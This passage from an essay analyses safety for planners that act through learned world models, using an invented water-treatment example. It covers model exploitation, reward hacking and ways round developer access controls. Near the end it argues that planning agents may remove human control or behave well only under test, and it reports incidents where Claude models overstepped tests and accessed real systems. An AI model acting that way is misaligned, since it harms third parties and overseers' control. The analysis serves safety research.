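An explicit planner should at least be easier to inspect. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, the forum post with the comment about Russell, argues that LeCun's design makes it much easier to do interpretability, the work of understanding what goes on inside an AI. The agent acts because its world model predicted a low-cost state, so each action has a definite cause and people know where to look for it. People could also search a plan for catastrophic states before the agent carries it out.

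The plant's planner could log each schedule it considered, along with the predicted chlorine and the cost. An engineer who found the large dose at the top of the list with a total of 100 would see at once that the penalty was too small. If a policy network had learned to give the same dose, the engineer would have only its weights and activations to examine.

The post lists some reservations. A sufficiently powerful agent might learn to predict the checks and plan around them. The boundaries between the modules could also blur, especially if developers train them all together. The world model or the configurator might then start to make choices of its own, and the log the engineer reads would no longer contain the real reasons for an action.

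Byrnes replied that he was more pessimistic, because he thinks interpretability looks extraordinarily hard in this design and would be even harder in others. Another reader objected that the world model is still a mass of numbers, and that someone could know which numbers represent the cost without knowing what they mean. Both objections have some force for a JEPA, because the engineer's log would depend on a readout and would omit any harm that lacked one. Byrnes is more optimistic about the boundaries, and thinks a world model can probably remain just a world model if its training is narrow enough.

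### Guardrails on learned world models

Robotics researchers have built something close to a guardrail on a learned world model. They call it a latent safety filter because it works on the model's internal representation, or latent state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents the filter as a way to handle failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as those involving liquids.

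The researchers first train a world model on recordings of the robot. A classifier then learns from labelled failures to produce a margin l(z), which is negative when the latent state z is a failure. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model's imagined futures produces a safety policy and a safety value V:

```
V(z) = min( l(z), the highest V(next z) that any action can reach )
```

V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. When V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. At the plant, the margin could be 4 minus the chlorine at the tap. Suppose the chlorine there is 3.0, but water with 4.5 milligrams is already on its way through the main. The margin is 1.0, but V is −0.5. A filter therefore has to step in while V is still positive. If the robot's proposed action would bring V down to a small threshold, the safety policy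 takes over.

V plays roughly the same role in the filter as the critic does in LeCun's planner. But LeCun's planner adds up costs over time, so lower costs in one hour can offset an overdose in another. V depends only on the worst moment, so lower costs at other times can't offset the overdose.

The filter overrides the actions of a separate policy, whereas LeCun's guardrails would shape the planner's own search. The experiments are still relevant because his design would need many of the same parts, including learned predictions and a learned estimate of danger beyond the planner's horizon.

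Switching suddenly to a safety policy can interrupt the task. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, studied a smoother filter that would adjust each action only as much as necessary. They found that the value functions from existing methods don't support such a filter, partly because reinforcement learning trains them only on data from the safety policy. This makes them inaccurate for the actions that the ordinary policy would take, which are the ones a smooth filter has to evaluate.

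*AnySafe* (2025) lets users change the safety rule while the robot is operating by supplying an image of the situation to avoid, much as the V-JEPA 2 researchers gave their robot a photograph of its goal. This is convenient, but the rule is no longer the fixed guardrail that LeCun wants, and the protection depends on who chooses the image.

All of these filters rely on a world model that may be wrong. To address this, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe. It trains several predictors and takes strong disagreement among them as a sign that the world model's predictions are unreliable. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compared their own method with that filter, the original one and another called ACoFi.

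Their method compares each prediction with what the robot's cameras show a moment later. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and evaluates safety at the worst state within that radius. Suppose the plant's model predicts 3.2 milligrams. If the recent errors give a radius of 0.2, the worst case is 3.4 and the schedule goes ahead, but if they give a radius of 0.9, the worst case is 4.1 and the filter blocks it.

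In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle. The world model learned from 1,500 drives on normal ground, and the researchers then added a slippery zone where the car went one and a half times as fast. The car crashed with the other filters. The predictors in the uncertainty-aware filter kept giving similar predictions because they were all wrong in the same way. ACoFi checks whether its safety estimates are consistent with each other, and they remained consistent. Cao and Bansal's filter detected a jump in prediction error when the car entered the zone and steered it away in time.

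In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers counted successes, failures and unfinished attempts. When the world model had only its natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the alternatives. They then made the model worse by changing its time step or giving it old camera images. Their filter still had the most successes, but more attempts went unfinished, partly because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume the task after an interruption.

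The uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures under these changes, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the safety policy until the robot stalled. Byrnes considered a similar remedy for his own objection, a penalty on plans unlike anything in the AI's experience, but expected the obvious versions to cripple the AI's ability to learn and do research. The stalled robot shows the same trade-off on a small scale. Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished shelf is still much better than a broken vase, since the robot can try again.

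The last test used a real robot arm to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while the other two did well. When the camera images were about two-thirds of a second old, the best of the alternatives rescued half as many attempts as Cao and Bansal's filter. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was within the arm's limit of 67.

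These results suggest that feedback from the world can make up for some errors in a world model. They don't amount to safety by construction, and Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal safety guarantee. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the vase task, there is at least a 95% chance that the error exceeds it on no more than 30% of the steps, plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For an attempt of 170 steps, the bound is 40%. The bound also assumes that the new attempt resembles the ones used for calibration, which may stop being true once the filter starts to intervene.

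The feedback also has to arrive in time. A robot arm gets a new image 15 times a second, so a bad prediction shows up almost at once. If chlorine takes three hours to reach the tap, the water plant's operators would discover the model's error only after three hours of wrong doses.

The classifier for the vase task learned from 1,286 recorded failures. A water company can't overdose a town to collect similar examples, but for chlorine it doesn't need them because it can write down the limit. Nobody has a formula for the harms to people that Byrnes has in mind, and nobody should collect examples of the worst ones.

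## How a planner's search magnifies world-model errors

A robot's safety filter assesses one proposed action at a time, while a planner compares hundreds or thousands of plans and carries out the one with the best score. If the world model misses the harm in a few of those plans, the planner can end up choosing one of them most of the time, even though such errors are rare.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The plant's planner generates 1,000 dosing schedules, 100 of which would overdose the town. The world model has a 1% chance of missing each harmful schedule, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm. A constraint then removes every schedule that the model predicts would cause an overdose.

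On average, one harmful schedule gets through along with the 900 safe ones. Software that chose at random from these would overdose the town about 0.1% of the time. But a planner takes the cheapest, and the harmful schedules may well be the cheapest, since one large dose costs less than steady dosing. In that case the planner chooses a harmful schedule whenever at least one gets through. With a miss rate m and h harmful candidates:

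```
P(overdose) = 1 − (1 − m)^h = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%
```

| Candidates | Harmful ones | Miss rate | Chance of an overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

Cutting the miss rate tenfold helps about as much as cutting the number of candidates tenfold, so a sensible budget for the world model has to take the planner into account. If an engineer spent a year making the model ten times as reliable, raising the planner's candidate count from 1,000 to 10,000 could cancel the gain.

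The 63% figure assumes that the misses are independent. If they all have the same cause, such as a reservoir sensor that the model has learned to discount, the model misses either all 100 harmful schedules or none, and the chance of an overdose falls to 1%. But that cause will still be present when the planner runs again ten minutes later, so the 1% is the chance that the plant overdoses the town repeatedly until somebody retrains the model.

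Ordinary calibration measurements would not reveal this. Of the schedules that pass the constraint, 99.9% are safe, so a model that gives each one a 0.1% chance of an overdose is well calibrated on average. But 63% of the schedules the planner carries out are harmful. The engineer should therefore measure calibration on the schedules the planner selects, in a simulator or a test tank, and repeat this whenever someone changes the planner.

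LawZero's guarantee of epistemic caution has a similar gap, because it limits only the share of queries that get overconfident answers. If a planner sends a thousand queries and acts on the most attractive answer, a tiny share of overconfident answers can decide most of its actions. The same problem arises when the guardrail check screens another company's agent. If the agent can resubmit variations of a harmful action, and the check misses each one independently with probability 1%, the agent has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in a hundred attempts.

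### Model exploitation

A planner tends to choose actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them, a problem researchers call model exploitation. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber compared it to players finding a bug in a video game that gives them unlimited lives. A controller trained inside a learned model can exploit flaws that the real environment doesn't have, usually by going to states far from the training data. Ha and Schmidhuber made this harder by having the model predict a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one.

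*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, says the cause is that the model learns from recorded states but is queried during planning about the states that the planner's own choices would lead to. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data wherever the planner exploits the model, allowing for the model's uncertainty, and limiting how far errors can build up over a long plan. Researchers are still working on much the same remedies.

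More accurate models reduce the problem but probably can't eliminate it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, in which one policy does better than another in reality but worse according to the model. It proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, every imperfect model allows at least one reversal, unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same. But a reversal between two nearly equal policies does little harm, and the theorem doesn't show that a planner will find a serious one.

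The paper also proves that any case of model exploitation has an equivalent in reward hacking, where the forecasts are right but the objective is wrong. An engineer who saw only that the plant's planner had picked the large dose couldn't tell whether to repair the world model or the cost function.

### Evidence from learned world models

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, made one of the clearest measurements of exploitation in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). They studied gradient planners, which improve a plan by following the slope of the cost. They used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features, to move a ball through PointMaze, a simulated maze. For 50 trajectories the model had not trained on, they compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance in the simulator.

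As the gradient planner worked, the predicted distance fell but the simulated distance did not, so the gap grew. The cross-entropy method, which samples plans instead, produced practically no gap. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that following a gradient leads more easily into states outside the training data. This raises a concern about LeCun's architecture, which he designed with gradient planning in mind. Two search methods can also exploit the same model to very different degrees, so the number of candidates is not the only factor.

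Sampling planners have a milder form of the problem. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested DINO-WM and a similar model, JEPA-WM, by running the candidate plans in a simulator to see their actual outcomes. It scored the candidate each model ranked highest by its regret, on a scale where 0 is the best candidate available and 1 is the average for a random pick. With JEPA-WM on PointMaze, regret rose from 0.39 in the first round of the search to 0.61 in the last. On Push-T, where the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position, it rose from 0.31 to 0.58. In a robot-arm task it rose from 0.34 to 0.94, close to chance.

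Zhang and Li argue that the last candidates are hard to rank because the same score has already selected them over several rounds, leaving mostly the differences that the score measures worst. So the model's ranking became less useful as the search went on, but unlike in the 1,000-schedule example, the search didn't converge on disasters.

More search usually helped. A small search scored 320 plans and a large one 9,000. On Push-T, the large search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. On PointMaze, replanning after each action raised the success rate of the large search from 77.1% to 91.0%. Most random plans fail at these tasks, so a planner has to search widely to find a good one, and nothing made the planner especially likely to choose bad plans. The danger at the plant comes from the link between low cost and harm, which these tasks don't have.

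The same experiments include a test of which layer is at fault. Zhang and Li re-ranked the final candidates by applying the same cost function to the state each plan actually reached instead of the predicted one. On PointMaze, regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error was in the forecasts. On Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so perfect forecasts would hardly have helped, and the cost function itself needed work. The plant's engineer could run this test in a simulator before deciding how to spend the year.

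Whether more search helps also depends on what the training data cover. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, trained video world models on recordings of a simulated robot pushing blocks on a table. In most recordings the robot took a default action, and the researchers varied how often it took a different one. Regret again ran from 0 for the best action to 1 for a random one. When 5% of the recordings showed other actions, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed at about 0.75 regardless of how many candidates the planner scored.

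More realistic video did not reliably lead to better decisions. Kim and colleagues found that the 22% of decisions with the best videos, by a common measure of image quality, had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. *World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark in which an agent acts on a world model's predictions in four kinds of task, also reports large gaps between visual quality and task success.

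A planner can also cause more collisions when it uses a world model with lower prediction error. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested four world models with the same planner, which steered a simulated robot past 12 obstacles. A group of three networks predicted the robot's future with about 40% less error than a single learned network, but the robot collided in 38% of episodes when the planner used the group and 14% when it used the single network.

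Kim and colleagues propose a certificate that is closer to what the engineer needs. It takes the predicted advantage of the planner's choice over an alternative and subtracts the model's error multiplied by a coverage term. The coverage term grows when the recordings rarely contain the actions being compared. Suppose the large dose appears to save 50, the model's typical error is 10, and the coverage term is 8 because the plant has hardly ever used such a dose. The certificate is 50 − (10 × 8) = −30, so the engineer shouldn't rely on the apparent saving. In the block-pushing task, the decisions that passed had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others.

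### Remedies in each layer

| Layer | Remedy | Effect in the 1,000-schedule example | Drawback at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Train on the cases that planners choose | Fewer misses among the cheapest schedules | Someone has to try out risky schedules |
| Cost function | Penalise uncertain forecasts | Some of the missed schedules stop being cheap | Confident errors escape the penalty |
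| Planner | Plan less far ahead | Fewer misses, because errors have less time to build up | Chlorine takes three hours to reach the furthest tap |
| Planner | Search less | Fewer harmful candidates, or less pressure towards the cheapest | The pumps cost more to run |
| Deployment layer | Add a check that doesn't use the model | The check catches some harmful schedules that the model missed | It covers only harms that an instrument can detect in time |

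#### Penalties for uncertainty

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) argues that targeted handling of uncertainty effectively reduces a planner's exploitation of model errors. Wang found that increasing the weight of a simple uncertainty penalty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The model's uncertainty was high where the view was ambiguous or the data were sparse, and had little to do with how close the robot was to an obstacle. The penalty pushed the robot into predictable places, including narrow corridors.

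A small network trained on records of past collisions cut the rate to 14%, and a cost based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut it to 1%. But the planner's only other cost was the distance to the goal, so without the uncertainty penalty it had no reason to avoid obstacles. The experiment shows that uncertainty is a poor substitute for a measure of harm, but not whether an uncertainty penalty would help a planner that already had a limit on chlorine. Wang also expects such penalties to work better where the planner can observe everything and the costs change smoothly.

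Kim and colleagues compared several cautious scoring rules across four tasks. When 5% of the recordings showed other actions, the standard model had an average regret of 0.26. Two rules that used one model's pessimistic estimate had an average regret of 0.28, and a pessimistic rule that combined ten models had 0.24. The ten-model rule seems worth using if it takes little extra computation, but it won't make up for missing data.

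#### Training on planner-chosen cases

A more direct remedy is to run the plans the planner chooses, record what happens and train the model on the results. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) recommends doing this with the planner's failures, then retraining the planner and repeating the process. Agrawal and colleagues tested a version in which a simulator supplied the true outcomes. They also tried adversarial training, which slightly alters the recorded states and actions to increase the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. The table gives success rates, with the cross-entropy method for comparison. In the Wall task, the planner must get from one room to another through a door.

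| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Trained on planner-chosen cases | Adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on planner-chosen cases helped in only one of the three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data may not be the main cause of the gap for gradient planners. Adversarial training smoothed the cost surface, which left fewer false low points where the planner could get stuck.

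Where data are missing, new recordings help a lot, but the actions the planner ranks highest aren't the best ones to record. Kim and colleagues started from a model with a regret of 0.73 and added 300 recordings. Regret fell to about 0.30 when they chose actions missing from the old data, and to 0.31 when they chose actions evenly. It fell to 0.34 when they recorded the action the model ranked best, and to 0.38 when they recorded the actions it was most uncertain about, the same as when they added more of the old kind of data. Recording the top-ranked action reveals one error at a time, while filling in the missing actions can correct errors the planner hasn't reached yet.

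*RENEW* (2026) proposes using preferences to repair an exploited model. That might suit harms that people can recognise more easily than they can measure.

#### Shorter horizons

Errors build up because each prediction is the starting point for the next. If every ten-minute step overestimates chlorine decay enough to lower the forecast by 2%, the forecast is about 11% too low after an hour and 30% after three. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a task where a simulated two-link arm swings upright, and attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at each step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

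The plant can't plan only an hour ahead, because some of the harm comes later. LeCun's critic is meant to cover those later costs, but it is a learned model too, and the planner can exploit its errors. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a learned cost that had been trained only on real images. On one published world model, its error was 74% higher for imagined states than for real ones. Training the cost on both kinds of state reduced the difference to 11%. On the paper's own world model the difference was only 3%, and the problem had gone unnoticed there. A critic that works with one world model may therefore need retraining for the next.

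#### Less search

Comparing fewer schedules is the easiest remedy to implement, but the Push-T results show how much it can reduce performance. The planner could instead score all 1,000 schedules and choose at random from the 50 lowest-cost ones that pass. On average one of those is harmful, so the chance of an overdose is about 2% instead of 63%. Alignment researchers call this kind of planner a quantilizer. Choosing at random from the best fraction q of the candidates is at most 1/q times as likely to cause harm as choosing at random from all of them, however strongly low cost correlates with harm.

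This might reduce performance only slightly. After the large search on PointMaze, Zhang and Li found that the top-scored candidate succeeded 75.7% of the time and a random one from the last round 76.9%. However, thirty rounds of selection had already pushed all those candidates towards low predicted costs. The 1/q limit offers little protection unless the planner draws its candidates from a source that is already fairly safe, such as schedules that operators have used before.

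*Skill-JEPA* (2026) does something similar by training the planner's first proposals to resemble the recorded data. This bounds the model's average error on those proposals, but the bound no longer applies directly once the search starts to refine them.

### Planner-chosen data and Scientist AI

Training on cases the planner chooses creates a loop in which the model's forecasts determine the schedule, the schedule determines the readings, and the readings train the model. Consequence-invariance rules out this loop within a training run, but developers may still add the readings to the dataset for a later run.

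The plant could therefore run its planner for a month, log every schedule and reading, and train a new Predictor on the enlarged archive. The logs should include the conditions under which the planner chose each dose, so that the new Predictor can separate the effect of the dose from that of a muddy river.

So the conflict is mostly about speed. A planner that runs every ten minutes makes 4,320 decisions in a 30-day month, and could exploit the same blind spot in many of them before the next Predictor is ready. A simulator or test tank would let the engineer find some of these errors before deployment. But the archive should label a simulator's outputs as simulated, because they may be wrong about the town.

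A less obvious conflict concerns the weighting of old data. Kim and colleagues also gave more weight to recordings that resembled the planner's likely choices. Together with a correction for rarely recorded actions, this cut regret from 0.25 to 0.14 without any new recordings. The weighting uses no feedback from deployment, but it would probably still break a requirement set by Bengio and colleagues, that the mix of training questions stay the same under the relabellings of future events that define consequence-invariance. This is because the weights depend on the planner's choices, which depend on the outcomes its cost function favours. Selecting cases because the archive lacks them wouldn't depend on anyone's preferred outcome, and it was also the better way to collect new recordings.

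Adversarial training uses a fixed set of recordings, so it avoids the feedback problem, but it would give the Predictor a slightly false target. It trains the model to predict the same outcome when the action changes by a small amount. If a dosing valve sticks open above a certain setting, a small change near that setting can greatly change the outcome, and an accurate Predictor has to predict that.

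## Controlling who can attach a planner

The remedies for model exploitation only help if whoever runs the planner uses them. The contractor who attached a second planner at the plant to cut the chemicals bill had no reason to penalise uncertain forecasts or search less. To stop that contractor, somebody has to control who can use the world model, how often, and with what equipment. How much of this the developer can control depends on the form the model is supplied in.

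### What each form of access allows

| Access | What the user can do | What the developer still controls | Controls that act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on a web page | Ask questions by hand | The weights, the scaffold and every answer | Logins, query filters, the guardrail check |
| Programmatic queries | Call the model from a loop of their own | The weights and the check on each answer | Identity checks, rate limits, monitoring |
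| Hosted fine-tuning | Change what the model predicts | The servers and any checks that run on them | Screening of training data, tests before use |
| Possession of the weights | Run and alter the model unobserved | Nothing technical | Weight security beforehand, licences and law afterwards |

If the developer of the plant's forecaster offers it only as a web page, a person can still do the planner's job by typing in one schedule after another and noting the answers. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 schedules would take more than five hours, which is too slow for a plant that needs a decision every ten minutes but not for somebody who needs only one plan.

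With programmatic access, the contractor's own code sends the questions, and the developer's scaffold no longer controls what happens. The guardrail check still examines each answer, but the contractor runs the cost function, compares the schedules and commands the pumps. The check also becomes less reliable, because the harm an answer does depends on who or what acts on it. A program would send the dose straight to the pumps after a strange forecast that an operator might have questioned. An identity check that establishes what the customer is building would therefore improve the harm estimate as well as keep some people out.

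Rate limits restrict how many schedules a planner can test. The plant's planner scores 1,000 schedules every ten minutes, or 144,000 a day. A limit of 1,000 questions a day would leave it about seven schedules per decision. In the invented example where a tenth of the schedules were harmful and the model missed 1% of those, that would cut the chance of an overdose from 63% to about 0.7%. The contractor could evade the limit with 144 accounts, which is one reason to combine rate limits with identity checks. The limit would also do little against a planner that gets its proposals from a good language model, since a few well-chosen schedules may be enough.

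Monitoring can pick out a planner's traffic, because a person wouldn't type a thousand questions that differ only in the schedule and repeat them every ten minutes. However, software that only prints the best schedule for an operator sends the same questions. The developer can't tell which is happening, because the code that prints the schedule or carries it out runs on a computer the developer can't see. The water company can tell, because its pump controller can record each command and who sent it. The company should probably not let forecasting accounts send any commands.

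The contractor could also copy the model by saving the questions and answers and training a new model on them, a technique called distillation. For a model as small as the plant's, one day's 144,000 answers would probably be enough. Copying a broad Predictor would take far more, but the developer's rate limits and checks wouldn't apply to any working copy.

With hosted fine-tuning, customers continue a model's training on the developer's servers. Further training can change a model substantially. In *V-JEPA 2*, a second round of training made a video model usable by a planner. Screening might not have flagged the data for that round, because the recordings contained no rewards. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, told Jakub Kraus on the Center for AI Policy Podcast that retraining a model that only imitates people might unlock abilities it never shows when imitating them,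 though he wasn't sure how easily.

Fine-tuning is a particular problem for LawZero's design. A customer could reward the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, which would break consequence-invariance. The guardrail check would then take its harm estimates from the altered network. The developer could restore the check by keeping an untouched copy of the Predictor solely for that purpose, but this would not restore the honesty of the altered network's forecasts.

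Anyone with the weights can delete the check along with the rest of the scaffold. The developer gets no logs and can't close the account, so it has to take any technical precautions before the weights leave its computers.

### One model under two sets of rules

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. The two products differ only in the deployment layer, which makes the case useful here even though they are language models rather than world models of LeCun's kind.

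When the first pair came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that under the safeguards, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on certain topics. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Some users are affected more than that average shows. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post on the September versions, notes a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to the same post, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests happened while the fallback model was answering. A fallback needs its own safety testing, just as the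 plant does when a check interrupts a high-dose flush.

Anthropic's rules sort people by subject matter and don't stop anyone from attaching a planner. The company advertises that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which presumably took a scaffold that calls the model many times. A contractor who used Fable to run the town's pumps would probably trigger neither safeguard, because chlorine dosing is an ordinary engineering question. The arrangement is evidence that a developer can offer one model on different terms to different people, but it is little evidence of whether a developer can tell a dangerous planner from a useful one.

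A developer that hosts a model can also withdraw it. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models under government directives. No government could withdraw a model that was already on thousands of private computers.

### World models that anyone can download

Meta released the code for V-JEPA 2 publicly, most of it under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The licence forbids no particular use, so a contractor who ran a town's pumps with the model would not be violating it. Anyone can also download the weights, including those for the version that accepts a robot arm's movements as input. Meta has therefore already done the extra training that a planner for robot arms depends on.

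Recalling the weights would be hopeless. The encoder's roughly 1 billion parameters and the action predictor's 300 million take up about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. Even if every copy disappeared, a well-equipped laboratory could make its own version, because Meta's researchers built the training set from publicly available video so that others could reproduce the work.

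The release probably added little danger, since a person who owns a robot arm can already program it to hit things. It has also helped safety research. The researchers who measured how planners exploit world models could run a model thousands of times and look inside it, which is much easier with a downloaded copy than through a company's interface.

Some developers release open models under licences that forbid certain uses. A breach gives the developer grounds to sue, but the developer first has to find out about it, and it receives no usage data from downloaded copies. Licence terms are therefore most useful against companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

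AMI Labs plans to continue some of this openness. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said that the company will publish papers and make much of its code open source, but that doesn't commit it to releasing the weights of its finished models. Whether it releases the weights will probably affect access more than the papers do, because the cost of training is what keeps most people from having their own strong world model.

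### Who answers for the planner in law

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a model from the systems that people build with it. For example, one company might supply a broad forecasting model, a software firm might use it to build a pump planner, and a water company might run the planner.

If the model counts as general-purpose, its supplier must document it and give the software firm the information needed to build on it safely. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The supplier of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, including its weights.

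The software firm is the provider of an AI system. The Act lists safety components in the water supply as a high-risk use, for which the provider must ensure risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The water company, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance.

These roles can shift. If the water company buys a forecaster sold only for advice and connects it to the pumps, it changes the system's intended purpose. If that change makes the system high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. As written, this rule is close to what participants in the debate over planners call for, because whoever attaches the planner becomes responsible for the result.

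The planner is less certain to count as a safety component. The Act's definition includes parts whose failure endangers people's health, and a planner's failure could do that. But the Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as parts the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, which fits a guardrail check better than a planner that runs pumps. The check could therefore face stricter rules than the planner it is supposed to restrain.

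The high-risk duties also aren't in force yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is the one for uses such as water supply, and the later one is for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. For another year, then, this Act regulates the company that supplies the forecasting model much more than the firm that attaches a planner to it. (The legal limit on chlorine applies throughout, whoever or whatever runs the pumps.)

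Releasing a model openly further reduces the supplier's share of the duties, because the Act exempts suppliers of open models from much of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. V-JEPA 2 might not even count as general-purpose, because the European Commission's guidelines cover models that generate language, or images and video from text, and V-JEPA 2 produces abstract representations. In that case, nearly all the duties would fall on whoever builds a system with it. That seems reasonable for a model that moves a gripper, but much less reasonable for a future world model that could help plan almost anything.

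### Banning some planners outright

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article that Bengio co-wrote, proposes intervening before agents are deployed, by forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. They think the danger comes from the goal. When people can withhold reward from an agent that maximises it, the agent has an incentive to remove their control if it gets the chance. They argue that other long-term planners have the same incentive.

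It is hard to test these agents and approve the safe ones, because a valid test would have to offer the agent a real opportunity to escape, which it might take. Testers could fake the opportunity, but Cohen told Kraus that this works only until an agent recognises the trick. An agent that knows it has to pass a test before release has a reason to behave well during the test. Researchers could then learn nothing from years of good results with weaker agents about the first agent to recognise the trick. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers can verify that such an agent is safe.

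The definition usefully separates the world model from the planner. LawZero's Predictor isn't covered, because it doesn't produce plans or prefer any. A scaffold that uses the Predictor to search for the best ten-year plan is covered, and LeCun's actor would be too if it became capable enough. The ban wouldn't apply to the plant's planner, which looks one hour ahead and poses no threat to human control. But a strong Predictor would presumably be among the resources to control, since it is hard to build and the scaffold is easy to write.

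Cohen has also proposed a design called boxed myopic AI, which limits the agent's horizon. The agent talks to one person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. It may be able to predict how its words will affect the world afterwards, but those effects don't change its reward. Cohen concedes that this isolation would make the agent inconvenient for many commercial purposes. Presumably, companies would therefore accept the design only if a law required it.

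Regulators would need some measure of "sufficiently capable", and Cohen suggests finding proxies. Training compute, the obvious proxy, measures the model but not the planner, since a search through 10,000 schedules uses the same weights as a search through 1,000. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, calls compute thresholds insufficient and recommends looking at the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously. At the plant, an inspector could count the pump commands sent between human approvals. But that count is available only once the agent is running, and Cohen and colleagues want to stop dangerous agents before then.

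Cohen accepts that the ban would also catch some harmless agents. This drawback has grown since 2024, because companies now sell agents that work on their own for hours, and some of these may be close to the definition. Enforcement is the harder problem. Anybody with a strong enough model can write the planning loop in private, so the ban depends on controlling the models and the computers that run them, or only the computers if a model's weights are already public.

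### Theft and honest mistakes

Someone who steals the weights gets everything an open release would provide, except the licence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists model weight security among its blocking measures, along with isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. Another measure is to cap outgoing data. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take 100 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A model the size of V-JEPA 2 would take about six hours, so the cap would not protect small world models in this way.

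Identity checks also don't prevent mistakes by people who should have access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with good reason to have access. The testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on, as was their normal practice then, and the release safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

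Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four occurred in tests built by one evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search of its records, about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January 2026 and didn't come to light until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Monitoring of this kind can work, but here it took seven months, which would be too slow to prevent harm from a chlorine release.

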